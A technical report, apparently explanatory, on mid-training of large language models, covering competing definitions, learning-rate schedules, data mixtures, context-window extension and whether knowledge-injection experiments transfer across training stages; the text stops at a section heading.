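# Mid-training in language models, and whether results from injecting knowledge after post-training hold for pretraining

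## Training stages and the meaning of mid-training

Mid-training is a stage of training a large language model that comes between pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large general corpus, and post-training, which turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. During mid-training, developers train the model on a smaller, more selective set of text, such as mathematics, code, long documents and worked reasoning, usually mixed with some ordinary web text. The term came into use around 2024. The stage can be very large. For example, the K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used about 1.9 trillion tokens for mid-training in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

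Developers could also use mid-training to teach a model chosen facts or values. Researchers who study how models learn such material often add it to a finished model instead, because that costs far less. Whether their results also hold for documents added during mid-training or scattered through pretraining depends on how the stages differ.

### From random weights to an assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that really did come next, and the usual measure of error is the next-token loss:

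L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here θ is the model's weights (its adjustable numbers), xᵢ is the token at position i, and N is the number of tokens. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. An algorithm called the optimizer computes a small change to the weights that would lower the loss, then applies it. In the simplest form the update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The higher the learning rate, the more each batch of text changes the model. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training, which they call decay, annealing or cooldown. At intervals they save a full copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, from which they can resume the run or start several different ones.

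The loss has no term for truth, so training updates the weights by the same rule whether a sentence is true or false. A researcher can therefore train a model on documents about an invented event and then test what it has learned.

The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models are a convenient example of the whole sequence because *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) released the data, the code and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model started from random weights and covered 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from the web. The team then ran mid-training three times, each time on 50 billion tokens with the documents in a different order, and averaged the resulting weights. The paper puts mid-training at 5–10% of the training computation across the model family.

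The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or write another question, since either could follow on a web page. Post-training changes this, mainly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the developer trains the model on example conversations, normally with the same next-token loss but counting only the tokens of the assistant's reply. In RL, the model generates responses, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Walsh and colleagues used SFT, then training on preferred and rejected answers, then RL, and released the resulting models as OLMo 2-Instruct alongside the base models. In this report, "post-trained model" means a model like OLMo 2-Instruct.

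### Three definitions

Mid-training normally uses the same loss as pretraining, so something else has to mark where one ends and the other begins. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, observed that the term had no standard definition and proposed a working one. They treat training as a series of phases, each with its own data and objective and each starting from the weights that the last one left. Mid-training is then an intermediate phase between pretraining and post-training whose data are typically more specialised than the general corpus, but which keeps some of that corpus in the mixture. Its typical size falls between the sizes of its neighbours:

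|D_pre| > |D_mid| > |D_target|

where D_target is the post-training dataset. Among published models they found the phase taking anything from 2% to 20% of total training. The attraction of this definition is that anyone holding a training report can apply it, by looking up how many tokens the stage had and what fraction of them was general text.

Two surveys from October 2025 place the boundaries of mid-training elsewhere. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a bridge between pretraining and post-training that keeps the next-token objective of pretraining and uses curated data to strengthen particular skills, with some general data reserved to protect what the model has already learned. It separates mid-training from post-training largely by objective, since post-training uses the specialised objectives of SFT and RL. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*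 (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on what developers do late in a training run. It defines mid-training as "annealing-style phases" that refine the data, adapt the learning rate and extend the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

These definitions identify roughly the same stage in a model like OLMo 2 but differ on other models. In Mo and colleagues' comparison table, DeepSeek-V3 still qualifies even though it has no annealing phase, only two context-extension phases of 60 billion tokens each. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, longer documents alone might not count, because the criterion is a change in the kind of text. Their definition also doesn't include the learning rate. Liu and colleagues and Tu and colleagues both include general text in the mixture, which matters to anyone who wants to add documents. An added document then competes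 with a large amount of unrelated text for its effect on the weights, unlike in training on the added documents alone.

### Continued pretraining and curriculum learning

Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on new text with the next-token loss, often using text from a single field such as medicine or law. The procedure is very close to mid-training, and writers distinguish the two in at least three ways. Liu and colleagues distinguish them by data mixture, treating continued pretraining as the limiting case in which the share of general data falls to zero. Tu and colleagues distinguish them by continuity with the original run. They describe mid-training as deliberately blending in pretraining data and inheriting the original run's learning-rate dynamics, while continued pretraining starts without regard to the old data proportions or the optimizer's state (its running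 statistics about past gradients). Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, reports a third convention based on who does the training and when. Under this convention, mid-training is a planned stage in a developer's own pipeline, while continued pretraining usually begins from a model that someone else made.

Wolfe calls the boundary "somewhat blurry", and one of his examples shows why. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its model Composer 2 by training Kimi-K2.5, another developer's model, on a data mixture that was mostly code and then applying SFT and RL. This is continued pretraining by the ownership test, but it could well be mid-training by the mixture test if enough of the remaining data was general text. The mixture test seems better for questions about learning, since gradients do not depend on which company ran the earlier stage.

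Curriculum learning first meant presenting training examples in order of increasing difficulty or diversity, but the term now covers almost any deliberate ordering of data. Liu and colleagues describe mid-training as a coarse curriculum, in which the developer orders whole distributions of text by phase but does not sort the examples within each phase.

### Where the term came from

Developers were mid-training models before the practice had that name. *Zamba* (2024), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model, uses the term "annealing" and credits MiniCPM, a family of small models, with the first detailed public account of a two-phase schedule. In that account, the learning rate fell slowly over most of the pretraining data, then quickly over high-quality datasets that included instructions. The Zamba team suspected that earlier developers had done the same without disclosing it. Liu and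 colleagues now count MiniCPM among the mid-trained models.

OpenAI used the term "mid-training" on 4 April 2024 in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), which offered customers models built with "novel mid-training and post-training techniques". The example was a case-law model for Harvey, a legal software company, with the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of added legal data. OpenAI did not define the term. *OctoThinker* (2025), a study of how mid-training affects later RL, repeats a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, but the April post is earlier, and it may not be the first use either. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) later used the term for the stage in which the phi-3.5 models received more multilingual and long text. When Walsh and colleagues adopted it for OLMo 2, they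 credited the Phi developers and OpenAI, and noted that training in several self-supervised stages was not new.

OpenAI presented mid-training in the Harvey example as a way to put new knowledge into a model. Walsh and colleagues likewise write that the stage serves to "infuse new knowledge" and to repair weak skills. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a later handbook, treats "continued pretraining" and "annealing" as other names for the same stage, but says its purpose is to prepare the model for RL through habits such as checking and backtracking, and expressly not to teach new knowledge. That is what some developers want from the stage, but the next-token loss trains the model on facts as well as habits, so the model can still learn facts from the mid-training data. OpenAI's own evidence for knowledge gains is weak. It reported an 83% increase in factual responses from the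 Harvey model, but it had changed every step of training, so the figure cannot isolate the effect of mid-training.

### How far the label stretches

The content of the stage varies even among large developers. In *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), "midtraining" is the step that lengthens the context window from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, using a mixture of 30% newly selected long documents and 70% data from earlier training. In *Olmo 3* (2025), it is a run on 100 billion tokens meant to improve mathematics, code and other basic capabilities, and part of the mixture is synthetic reasoning and instruction data that resemble post-training material. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a mid-training run of about 100 billion tokens whose data come entirely from three reasoning datasets, two of which have "Post-Training" or "SFT" in their names. Because the data include no general text, the stage fails the mixture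 test of Liu and colleagues, and another team might have called it supervised fine-tuning.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) did mid-training at the small end of the range in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, a study of animal welfare. They generated a few thousand documents, many written as institutional reports, that associate being a helpful and honest AI system with compassion for sentient beings. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on these documents using a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. The documents totaled 5.12 million tokens, and the mid-training stage of K2-Horizon was about 370,000 times as large.

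Brazilek and Tidmarsh call their approach "mechanically equivalent" to synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which means training a model with the next-token loss on generated documents that present a chosen claim as true. Their comparison of documents with question-and-answer pairs started from the Instruct version of Llama, which had already been through post-training. In that experiment, the stage that the title calls midtraining therefore came after post-training and before a little more instruction tuning. The result is useful evidence about training a finished model on documents, but weak evidence about the stage that Liu and colleagues define.

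Another stretch concerns the objective. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, apply RL to ordinary text. Their method first measures how uncertain the model is about each token and selects a small set, moving from easier to harder tokens as training goes on. At each selected position the model writes out some reasoning and then commits to a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the real next token and 0 if it does not, combined with a second reward for keeping the reasoning close to a length budget that shrinks over time. All other tokens go through the normal next-token loss, and the total is

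L = L_RL + λ·L_NTP

with λ setting the weight of the next-token part. Tian and colleagues class this as mid-training because the text needs no human labels and because the stage prepares the model for later post-training. Tu and colleagues, with their insistence on the next-token objective, would have to leave at least the RL half out.

It is also unclear what kind of model mid-training starts from. Tian and colleagues argue that an earlier method called Reinforcement Pre-Training belongs to mid-training, since its starting model could already follow instructions and reason. That rules out pretraining, but it does not show that the method comes before post-training, because models mostly learn to follow instructions in post-training. Tian and colleagues' language-modelling experiments also use Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems, rather than a general web corpus. The word "mid-training"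 in a title therefore does not establish the objective, the amount of text, or whether the stage began with a base model, and those details have to come from the methods section.

### Injection and the transfer question

Injection means adding chosen documents to a model's training to measure their effect. The documents may describe an invented event, a rule for the model to follow, or a character for it to have. Whether findings from such experiments transfer from one part of training to another is three separate questions, and the answers could differ for the same finding.

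One question is whether a result from a post-trained model holds when the model is trained on the documents before post-training. The documents then act on a base model, which has not yet learned to behave as an assistant, and all of post-training follows, which may weaken their effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh warn that values learned in mid-training could "wash out". They tested this with a further round of ordinary instruction tuning on about 4,500 examples, but acknowledge that industrial post-training is far larger.

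A result from mid-training may not hold when the same documents are spread through pretraining. In mid-training, the model sees them close together and near the end of the run, often while the learning rate is falling. When they are spread out, they may be billions of tokens apart, and the model sees some when it has barely learned to form sentences. It is hard to predict which arrangement should work better, because early documents have more time to shape what the model learns afterwards, but the model also has more time to forget them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh lean towards the view that spreading works better. They suggest that their result may be a lower bound, and cite pretraining experiments by Tice and colleagues in which alignment documents placed near the end were somewhat less effective.

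It remains unclear whether results from small models and short runs hold at production scale. Liu and colleagues ran controlled experiments on mid-training itself with models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 128 billion tokens, and they leave larger scales to future work. The largest OLMo 2 model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 6.6 trillion tokens. Injection results are also harder to extrapolate because the number of documents and their share of the mixture cannot both stay fixed as the run grows. The 5.12 million tokens in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's animal-welfare study would make up about 0.0003% of K2-Horizon's mid-training data. Filling 1% of that stage would take 19 billion tokens of such documents, about 3,700 times as many.

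## What happens in a mid-training run

Developers start a mid-training run from pretrained weights, then change the learning rate, the data and the context window. They rarely change all three at the same time, so the effect of an added document depends partly on when in the run it appears.

### The learning-rate schedule

Many recent models follow a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, which the MiniCPM team proposed in 2024. The rate rises to a peak over the first few thousand steps, stays there for most of training, and falls at the end. In the notation of Tu and colleagues, slightly adapted, the rate at step s is

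η(s) = η_max · s/W, for 0 ≤ s < W (warmup)

η(s) = η_max, for W ≤ s ≤ T (stable)

η(s) = η_max · f(u), with u = (s − T)/(S − T), for T < s ≤ S (decay)

Here W is the step at which warmup ends, T the step at which decay begins, S the last step, and u the fraction of the decay completed. The function f starts at 1 and falls. A linear decay to 10% of the peak has f(u) = 1 − 0.9u, while the "1-sqrt" decay has f(u) = 1 − √u. A quarter of the way through the decay, the learning rate is at 77.5% of its peak with the linear form and 50% with the square-root form. Tu and colleagues summarise experiments by Hägele and colleagues in which the square-root form did best and longer decays helped, up to about 20% of all training tokens.

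The older cosine schedule begins to lower the learning rate as soon as warmup ends, so developers have to fix the length of the run in advance. Mo and colleagues point out that this leaves its intermediate checkpoints poorly suited to further training. With WSD, a developer can run a new decay on different data from any checkpoint in the stable period, which is convenient for comparing several sets of documents from one starting point.

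### Why loss falls when the rate falls

Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the training text. A model with a single weight θ shows what follows. Suppose the loss is ½hθ², where h is the curvature, and that the gradient noise has variance σ². Each step then multiplies θ by (1 − ηh) and adds a random kick of size proportional to η. After many steps the weight hovers around the minimum without settling, and the average excess loss is

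ησ² / (4 − 2ηh) ≈ ησ²/4 for small ηh.

Cutting the rate by a factor of ten removes about nine tenths of this excess. A low rate from the start would not work, because the distance to the minimum shrinks only by the factor (1 − ηh) per step, and in directions where h is small the model would hardly move. High rates cover distance and low rates reduce jitter. Real networks are not quadratic, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, start from an approximation with the same tension:

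Q = a₁B/(Dη) + a₂/√B + a₃η

where B is the batch size, D the number of training tokens, and the a's are positive constants. The first term stands for unfinished optimisation and falls as the rate rises, while the last grows with the size of each update.

ArchSpace, a public platform for testing changes to model architecture, includes baseline experiments that measure how much loss falls during the learning rate decay. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter model with the Qwen3.5 architecture eleven times on about 150 billion tokens, varying the peak learning rate and the batch size. In each run, the learning rate fell to 10% of its peak over the final 20% of steps. Loss fell by 0.09 to 0.18 during the decay, which is equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct next token by 9% to 20%. The data came from the same corpus throughout, so a switch to better text cannot explain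 the drop.

The order of the runs changed as well. Just before the decay, the run with a peak learning rate of 0.0008 and a batch of 4 million tokens had the lowest loss, and the run at 0.003 with the same batch size ranked eighth. At the end, the 0.003 run had the lowest loss and the 0.0008 run had the highest. The final losses all lay within 0.025 of each other, so the decay changed every run's loss by several times the differences the team was trying to measure. Wang and colleagues therefore compare runs only after the schedule has finished.

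This decay came at the end of pretraining, not during mid-training, and the sweep measured loss rather than the model's beliefs about particular facts. The result is still a good reason to distrust an injection experiment that compares two models while the learning rate is high. *K2-Horizon* reports another misleading checkpoint. About 20,000 steps into mid-training, the 3.7-billion-parameter model's scores dropped by roughly 28 points on MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge and reasoning) and roughly 15 points on GSM8K (school mathematics), with no matching jump in the training loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested.

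### The starting weights

Five of the six K2-Horizon models finished pretraining with the learning rate still at its peak, so they still had all of the jitter. The team started mid-training for these models from the averaged weights of several checkpoints. For the flagship, which has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token, it averaged four checkpoints about 50 billion tokens apart. *K2-Horizon* treats this averaging as an implicit learning-rate decay. This fits the one-weight model above, in which averaging n checkpoints with independent errors divides the excess loss by n, much as a lower rate would. The team skipped averaging for the smallest model, which has 0.9 billion parameters, because it had already gone through a cosine decay.

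Developers can also average models after mid-training, as Walsh and colleagues did with OLMo 2 runs that saw the data in different orders. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they combined three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion. In an injection experiment, averaging before mid-training combines models that haven't seen any of the added documents, while averaging afterwards combines models that saw them at different moments, which may blur effects that depend on the order.

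### K2-Horizon stage by stage

Mid-training of the flagship model used about 1.9 trillion tokens, or 11% of its training up to that point, in four stages. In the first stage, the team raised the learning rate back to its pretraining peak over 1,250 steps, then cut it linearly to 10% of that peak and kept it there for the other three stages. The scores below are from the end of each stage on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge).

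| Stage | Context window | Tokens | Learning rate | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32k | 1.09 trillion | 0.00014 falling to 0.000014 | 70.7 | 81.3 | 89.1 |
| 2 | 128k | 0.50 trillion | 0.000014 | 78.0 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 512k | 0.12 trillion | 0.000014 | 78.1 | 91.9 | 89.3 |
| 4 | 512k | 0.20 trillion | 0.000014 | 84.9 | 92.5 | 89.5 |

Between the first stage and the last, the science score rose by 14 points and the general knowledge score by 0.4. The learning rate was already at its minimum, so its decay cannot explain the improvement. The change of data may explain it, but the context window grew over the same period, and the table does not isolate the effect of either. The loss fell from 0.81 to 0.65 within the first stage and reached 0.41 by the end of the fourth. This decline is even harder to interpret, because the text was different in each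 stage and some text is easier to predict.

The schedule also allows a rough estimate of how much an added document's position could matter. The learning rate averaged about 55% of its peak in stage 1 and 10% afterwards, so the model would train on a document placed at random in stage 1 with about 5.5 times the step size used for one placed later. If each token is weighted by the learning rate at which the model saw it, stage 1 accounts for about 88% of mid-training. Early placement may still not work best, because later training could overwrite what the model learned in stage 1.

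### A German-English model and Olmo 3

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe the training of their model Soofi S in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, and call the equivalent stage annealing. They trained Soofi S on 20 trillion tokens at a constant peak learning rate of 0.001. They then switched to a more selective data mixture and lowered the rate to 1% of its peak over 5 trillion tokens, using a square-root decay. Benchmark scores were still rising fairly steeply, so they added 1.58 trillion tokens at the low rate. A last decay to zero over 0.3 trillion tokens brought no clear improvement, and they discarded its checkpoints. A plausible reason, based on the one-weight model, is that only about 1% of the original jitter remains to be removed once the rate is at 1% of its peak.

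The team did not average checkpoints or re-warm the learning rate between the plateau and the decay, and they kept the context window at 8k tokens through both. They then extended it to 1 million tokens in a phase that used 100 billion training tokens. Annealing and the long-context phase together made up about a quarter of all training tokens, more than the 2–20% that Liu and colleagues found among models with a mid-training stage. Loss dropped sharply as annealing began, which Droste and colleagues attribute to the switch of dataset. But the data and the learning rate changed together, so it is impossible to tell from the loss curve alone how much each contributed.

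Olmo 3's mid-training run was far smaller, at 100 billion tokens, but outsiders can examine its data, recipes and intermediate checkpoints. This also makes it well suited to experiments with injected documents. Wang and colleagues pretrained 1-billion-parameter models with the Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5 architectures on an Olmo 3 corpus, then trained each on about 10 billion tokens from Olmo 3's long-document mixture with a 64k context window.

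They used the Qwen3.5 version to test how far to raise the learning rate again. Pretraining had ended at 0.0003, and they tried mid-training peaks from there up to 0.003, the original peak. With a batch of 4 million tokens, the model scored 51.9 at 0.0003, 57.0 at 0.001 and 53.7 at 0.003 on RULER, a test of finding and tracking information in long inputs. With a batch twice as large, 0.003 did best of the three rates they tried. Some re-warming seems to help, though the best amount depends on the batch size and the task. The K2-Horizon team went back to the full peak and reused the pretraining batch size, so they didn't need a new search. A sweep on a model with 1 billion parameters doesn't show whether that was the best choice for one with 375 billion.

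The same experiment shows that a mid-training gain can easily be mistaken for new knowledge. On multiple-choice questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the Qwen3.5 version rose from 24.6, about the level of guessing among four options, to 60.9. When it had to produce the answer itself, its score fell from 32.7 to 30.1. The model had probably learned to handle multiple-choice questions while losing a little of its recall. Tests of injected facts therefore need more than one question format.

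### Choosing the mixture

Quality filtering usually comes first. Developers run classifiers over web text and keep the documents that score highest for educational value, density of knowledge or clear explanation. The K2-Horizon team used three classifiers on its pretraining corpus. Each classifier sorted the documents into 20 buckets, and the team gave each document the highest of its three results. About 15% of the 6.75 trillion tokens ended up in the top bucket. Taking the maximum preserves some variety because a document needs a high score from only one classifier. According to Tu and colleagues, developers combine raters in similar ways in mid-training but filter more finely.

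Developers then raise the share of data in the areas they want the model to improve in. SmolLM2, a family of small open models, began pretraining with 90% web text and 10% code. Mo and colleagues report that its final trillion tokens were 58% web text, 24% code, 14% mathematics and 4% synthetic textbooks. Xiaomi raised mathematics and code to about 70% of the annealing data for MiMo-7B. For Soofi S, developers instead raised the share of German, to 15.3% of an annealing pool of about 6.3 trillion tokens. The model went through that pool slightly more than once.

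The rest of the mixture is mostly replay data, general text of the kind the model saw in pretraining, which limits forgetting. Replay made up 84% of the mid-training data for OpenCoder, a code model, 70% for Llama 3 in the mixture that Tu and colleagues describe, and 60% for Zamba. Nobody has shown that one of these figures is right in general, and the amount of replay needed probably depends on how much the new data differ from the old. A large replay share also leaves less room for injected documents. At 70% replay, they have to share the remaining 30% with the mathematics, code and reasoning data.

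Trying every candidate mixture at full size would take far too much compute. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues ran "microanneals", shortened annealing runs on small subsets of the data, and used the most useful sources in the main run. RegMix, another method in Tu and colleagues' survey, trains many small models on different mixtures and fits a regression that predicts the performance of untried ones. Both methods assume that a mixture that beats another in a small trial will also beat it at full scale.

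*K2-Horizon* gives a reason to doubt this. The team compared three candidate pretraining mixtures, and its scaling laws predicted that the one that did best in runs with 1.5 billion parameters would do worst at 32 billion. Mathematics and instruction-style data helped small models quickly and then stopped helping, while the benefit of web text grew with model size. The team predicted this reversal but did not measure it, and the predicted gap between best and worst was only about two benchmark points. Still, small injection studies rely on the same kind of extrapolation when they recommend a mixture share.

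Researchers agree less about instruction data. Mo and colleagues cite MiniCPM's finding that such data worked better when introduced during annealing than when held back for fine-tuning. They contrast this with a DeepSeek experiment in which adding 5 million instruction samples late in pretraining gave about the same gains as adding them in supervised fine-tuning. The two teams used different models and data, so both results may be right.

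### Lengthening the context window

Most models learn the order of words through rotary position embedding (RoPE), and this needs adjusting before a model can handle text much longer than it saw in pretraining. RoPE splits the vectors that attention compares into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. At position m, pair j turns by m·θⱼ, where

θⱼ = b^(−2j/d)

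and d is the number of rotated dimensions and b is a constant called the base. When attention compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, which depends on how far apart they are. The first pair turns by one radian per token whatever the base. The later pairs turn much more slowly, and they tell the model about long distances.

The K2-Horizon flagship, for example, has a d of 64 and was pretrained on 8k-token sequences with a base of 500,000, so its slowest pair turned by only about 0.025 radians over a sequence. At 512k tokens with the same base, that pair would turn by about 1.6 radians, 64 times its pretraining maximum. The team raised the base to 1 million for the 32k stage and 10 million from 128k onwards. The slowest pair then turns by about 0.087 radians over 512k tokens, which is still 3.5 times its pretraining maximum, and training on long sequences has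 to adapt the model to this remaining increase.

A simpler method, position interpolation, divides every position by the same number. This keeps all the angles within the familiar range but squeezes neighbouring tokens together, so the model may lose fine detail about word order. Raising the base mostly avoids this problem because it barely affects the fast pairs. YaRN, a third method, blends the two approaches in different proportions across the pairs and adjusts how sharply attention focuses. Wang and colleagues applied it to their Olmo 3 version, but only in the layers that attend to the whole input, since the others attend only to a sliding window of nearby tokens. Of the 13 models in Tu and colleagues' table, 12 raised the base, some in combination with other methods. Soofi S needed no such change because it has no position embeddings. It gets information about token order from the 23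 of its 52 layers that process tokens in sequence.

The number of tokens developers use for this step varies widely. Tu and colleagues list amounts from 20 billion for Yi-Lightning to about 800 billion for Llama 3, whose context window grew from 8k to 128k in six stages. They call 25–30% long documents, with shorter text making up the rest, an "empirically validated sweet spot". Their table gives only weak support for that range, because it lists a share for just five of the 13 models, and two of those are well outside it, with 44% for MiniCPM and 75% for Qwen3. The evidence for keeping some short text in the mixture is better. Mo and colleagues cite two projects, ProLong-8B and Phi-4, in which training on long data alone could hurt performance. Phi-4 also did better with naturally long documents than with short ones joined together.

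A model with a longer context window may not use all of it equally well. After the third stage of mid-training, the K2-Horizon flagship scored 98.4% on RULER with 4k tokens of input and 90.7% with 128k. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 95.5% and 76.9%.

A single long sequence often holds several documents, so developers must decide whether the model can attend from one to another. Wang and colleagues blocked attention between documents and restarted the position count at each boundary. Droste and colleagues, following NVIDIA's recipe, allowed attention between documents in their long-context phase. This lets the model process an injected document together with the unrelated text before it, and it can learn unintended associations between the two.

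### The checkpoint handed to post-training

After mid-training, a model is still called a base model, but it may already behave much like an assistant. K2-Horizon's mid-training data included instructions and records of AI agents at work, in the same chat format the finished model uses. At the end of mid-training, the flagship model averaged 92.1 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Four comparable post-trained models scored between 91.4 and 94.3. If researchers inject documents late in such a run, the model has already learned much of what people usually associate with post-training.

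From this checkpoint, the team trained five copies with reinforcement learning, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with knowing when to decline to answer. The team then merged their weights into one model and ran supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens, more than three times as many as Olmo 3 used in mid-training. The fine-tuning included a final learning rate decay, so the K2-Horizon flagship finished its decay only in post-training.

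A late checkpoint can be a poor starting point for further training. When the team applied its mathematics training to a late mid-training checkpoint of the 0.9-billion-parameter model, the model's outputs became far less varied, and the team had to alternate between mathematics and coding instead. Mo and colleagues also cite work on "catastrophic overtraining", which found that models trained for too long became harder to fine-tune.

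### What developers leave out

Droste and colleagues complain that most open models are "weight-only releases", whose developers publish little about training beyond a total token count. Mo and colleagues' overview of models with disclosed mid-training datasets lists only five: MiniCPM, Zamba, MAP-Neo, OLMo 2 and SmolLM2. Some developers describe the shape of a learning rate schedule without giving its numbers. For Yi-Lightning, Tu and colleagues could report only that the learning rate fell from an unstated maximum to half that value, then to an unstated minimum. Published figures can also conflict. Mo and colleagues give the length of Llama 3's final annealing as 40 million tokens in their text but 40 billion in their table, and Tu and colleagues give 40 million.

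The more open projects also have gaps in what they release. Droste and colleagues publish only aggregate statistics for the sources they licensed commercially. The K2-Horizon team released its pretraining datasets, but for mid-training it lists pipelines for regenerating the data rather than the data itself.

Far less is public about the leading closed models. Neither Mo and colleagues' table of stages and data nor Tu and colleagues' tables of learning rates and context extension includes a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Outsiders generally do not know which checkpoint mid-training started from for these models, how the learning rate changed, what fraction of the data was replay, or how often any source was repeated. They also cannot tell whether a developer included documents about the model's own values or intended character, or when in the schedule it did so.

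## Whether mid-training achieves what other stages cannot

Developers of the leading closed models publish little about mid-training, so most evidence on what it contributes comes from open models and from small models that researchers trained to study it. Researchers usually claim that mid-training gives post-training a better starting point, so the model learns later tasks more easily and forgets less. Some go further, including Bharat Runwal, who led a large study of mid-training. In IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power*, he calls mid-training and RL "not interchangeable stages" and says that each does something the other cannot.

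If mid-training has effects that other stages cannot produce, knowledge-injection experiments at those stages are a poor guide to it. If it is only late pretraining on chosen data, its effects should follow from the number of tokens, the data mixture and the learning rate, which researchers could reproduce at other stages.

### A bound on forgetting

Liu and colleagues express the claim about a better starting point mathematically. Let J_P be the loss on general pretraining text and J_T the loss on the post-training data. Post-training starts from weights θ₀ and takes K steps of gradient descent on J_T with learning rate η. They define forgetting as the rise in J_P over these steps.

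Each step lowers J_T, but it also changes J_P. If the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions, J_P falls too, and if they point in opposite directions it rises. That is exact only for very small steps, so the bound needs a correction for curvature. Suppose the gradient of J_P changes by at most L_P for each unit of distance the weights move. Then

J_P(θₖ₊₁) − J_P(θₖ) ≤ −η⟨∇J_P(θₖ), ∇J_T(θₖ)⟩ + (L_P η²/2)‖∇J_T(θₖ)‖²

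The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when the gradients agree and negative when they conflict. Adding up this inequality over all K steps gives a limit on total forgetting, but the limit still contains the sum of the squared gradients. To remove it, suppose that J_T has a similar curvature limit L_T and that η is no larger than 1/L_T. Every step then lowers J_T by at least (η/2)‖∇J_T‖². Since J_T cannot fall below its lowest possible value, J_T*, the squared gradients add up to at most (2/η)(J_T(θ₀) − J_T*). Substituting this gives

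J_P(θ_K) − J_P(θ₀) ≤ −η Σₖ⟨∇J_P(θₖ), ∇J_T(θₖ)⟩ + L_P η (J_T(θ₀) − J_T*)

The first term measures the conflict between the two objectives along the path of post-training, and the second measures how far post-training still has to move the model. Mid-training on code before fine-tuning on code should lower J_T(θ₀), so fine-tuning would have to move the model less and could do less damage.

The inequality only gives an upper bound on forgetting, so lowering the bound doesn't guarantee less forgetting. Liu and colleagues do not claim that its assumptions hold for large language models in general. The inequality also isn't specific to mid-training. Any earlier training that lowers J_T(θ₀) by the same amount, including training on code mixed throughout pretraining, shrinks the second term equally.

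### Tests on small models

To test the idea, Liu and colleagues pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters from Pythia, an open series built for research. Pretraining used 128 billion tokens, mainly from C4, a filtered web corpus. In the mid-trained versions, one of five specialised sources replaced part of the web text from some point until the end of the run. The team then fine-tuned every model on four small datasets: Python code, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), general instructions (LIMA) and science questions (SciQ). The 1-billion-parameter model's losses after fine-tuning, averaged over five random seeds, were as follows.

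| Source mixed with web text | Python code | GSM8K | LIMA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.858 |
| Code (20%) | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.315 | 1.873 |
| Mathematics (12%) | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.310 | 1.876 |
| Instructions (5%) | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.856 |
| Knowledge and Q&A (20%) | 2.174 | 0.943 | 3.315 | 1.856 |
| Higher-quality web text (20%) | 2.175 | 0.943 | 3.314 | 1.857 |

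The code mixture raised the typical probability of the correct next token in Python by about a third, and the mathematics mixture raised it on GSM8K by about a tenth. The last three mixtures changed no result by more than 0.002. Gains were largest where the added source was more similar to the fine-tuning data than web text is. Liu and colleagues measured similarity by comparing how often each token occurs. Among the 70-million-parameter models, the correlation between this advantage in similarity and the improvement was 0.87. Token frequencies don't capture word order or meaning, so part of the benefit may come from familiarity with the vocabulary.

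The results on forgetting are less consistent. After GSM8K fine-tuning, the model with mathematics mid-training had a loss of 3.018 on web text, against 3.134 for the control, even though it had trained on less web text. The code mixture barely changed web-text loss after Python fine-tuning (3.070 against 3.075) and raised it after SciQ fine-tuning.

These numbers have several limitations. They measure loss, which counts indentation and punctuation as much as the parts of a program that determine whether it works. The mathematics mixture includes OpenMathInstruct, and *OctoThinker* traces that dataset's successor partly to GSM8K, so some of the mid-training may have been early training on the fine-tuning task. The null result for instruction data is also weaker than it looks, because that mixture began about 84 billion tokens into the run. That left room for roughly 2.2 billion tokens of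 instructions, compared with 23 billion tokens of code in the code run.

A bigger problem is that the code mixture began after only 12.6 billion tokens, just as the learning rate finished warming up. It then ran for about 115 billion tokens, nine times as long as the "pretraining" before it. Liu and colleagues define mid-training as shorter than pretraining, so the largest effect in the table comes from something much closer to pretraining with 20% code.

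### Start time and mixture share

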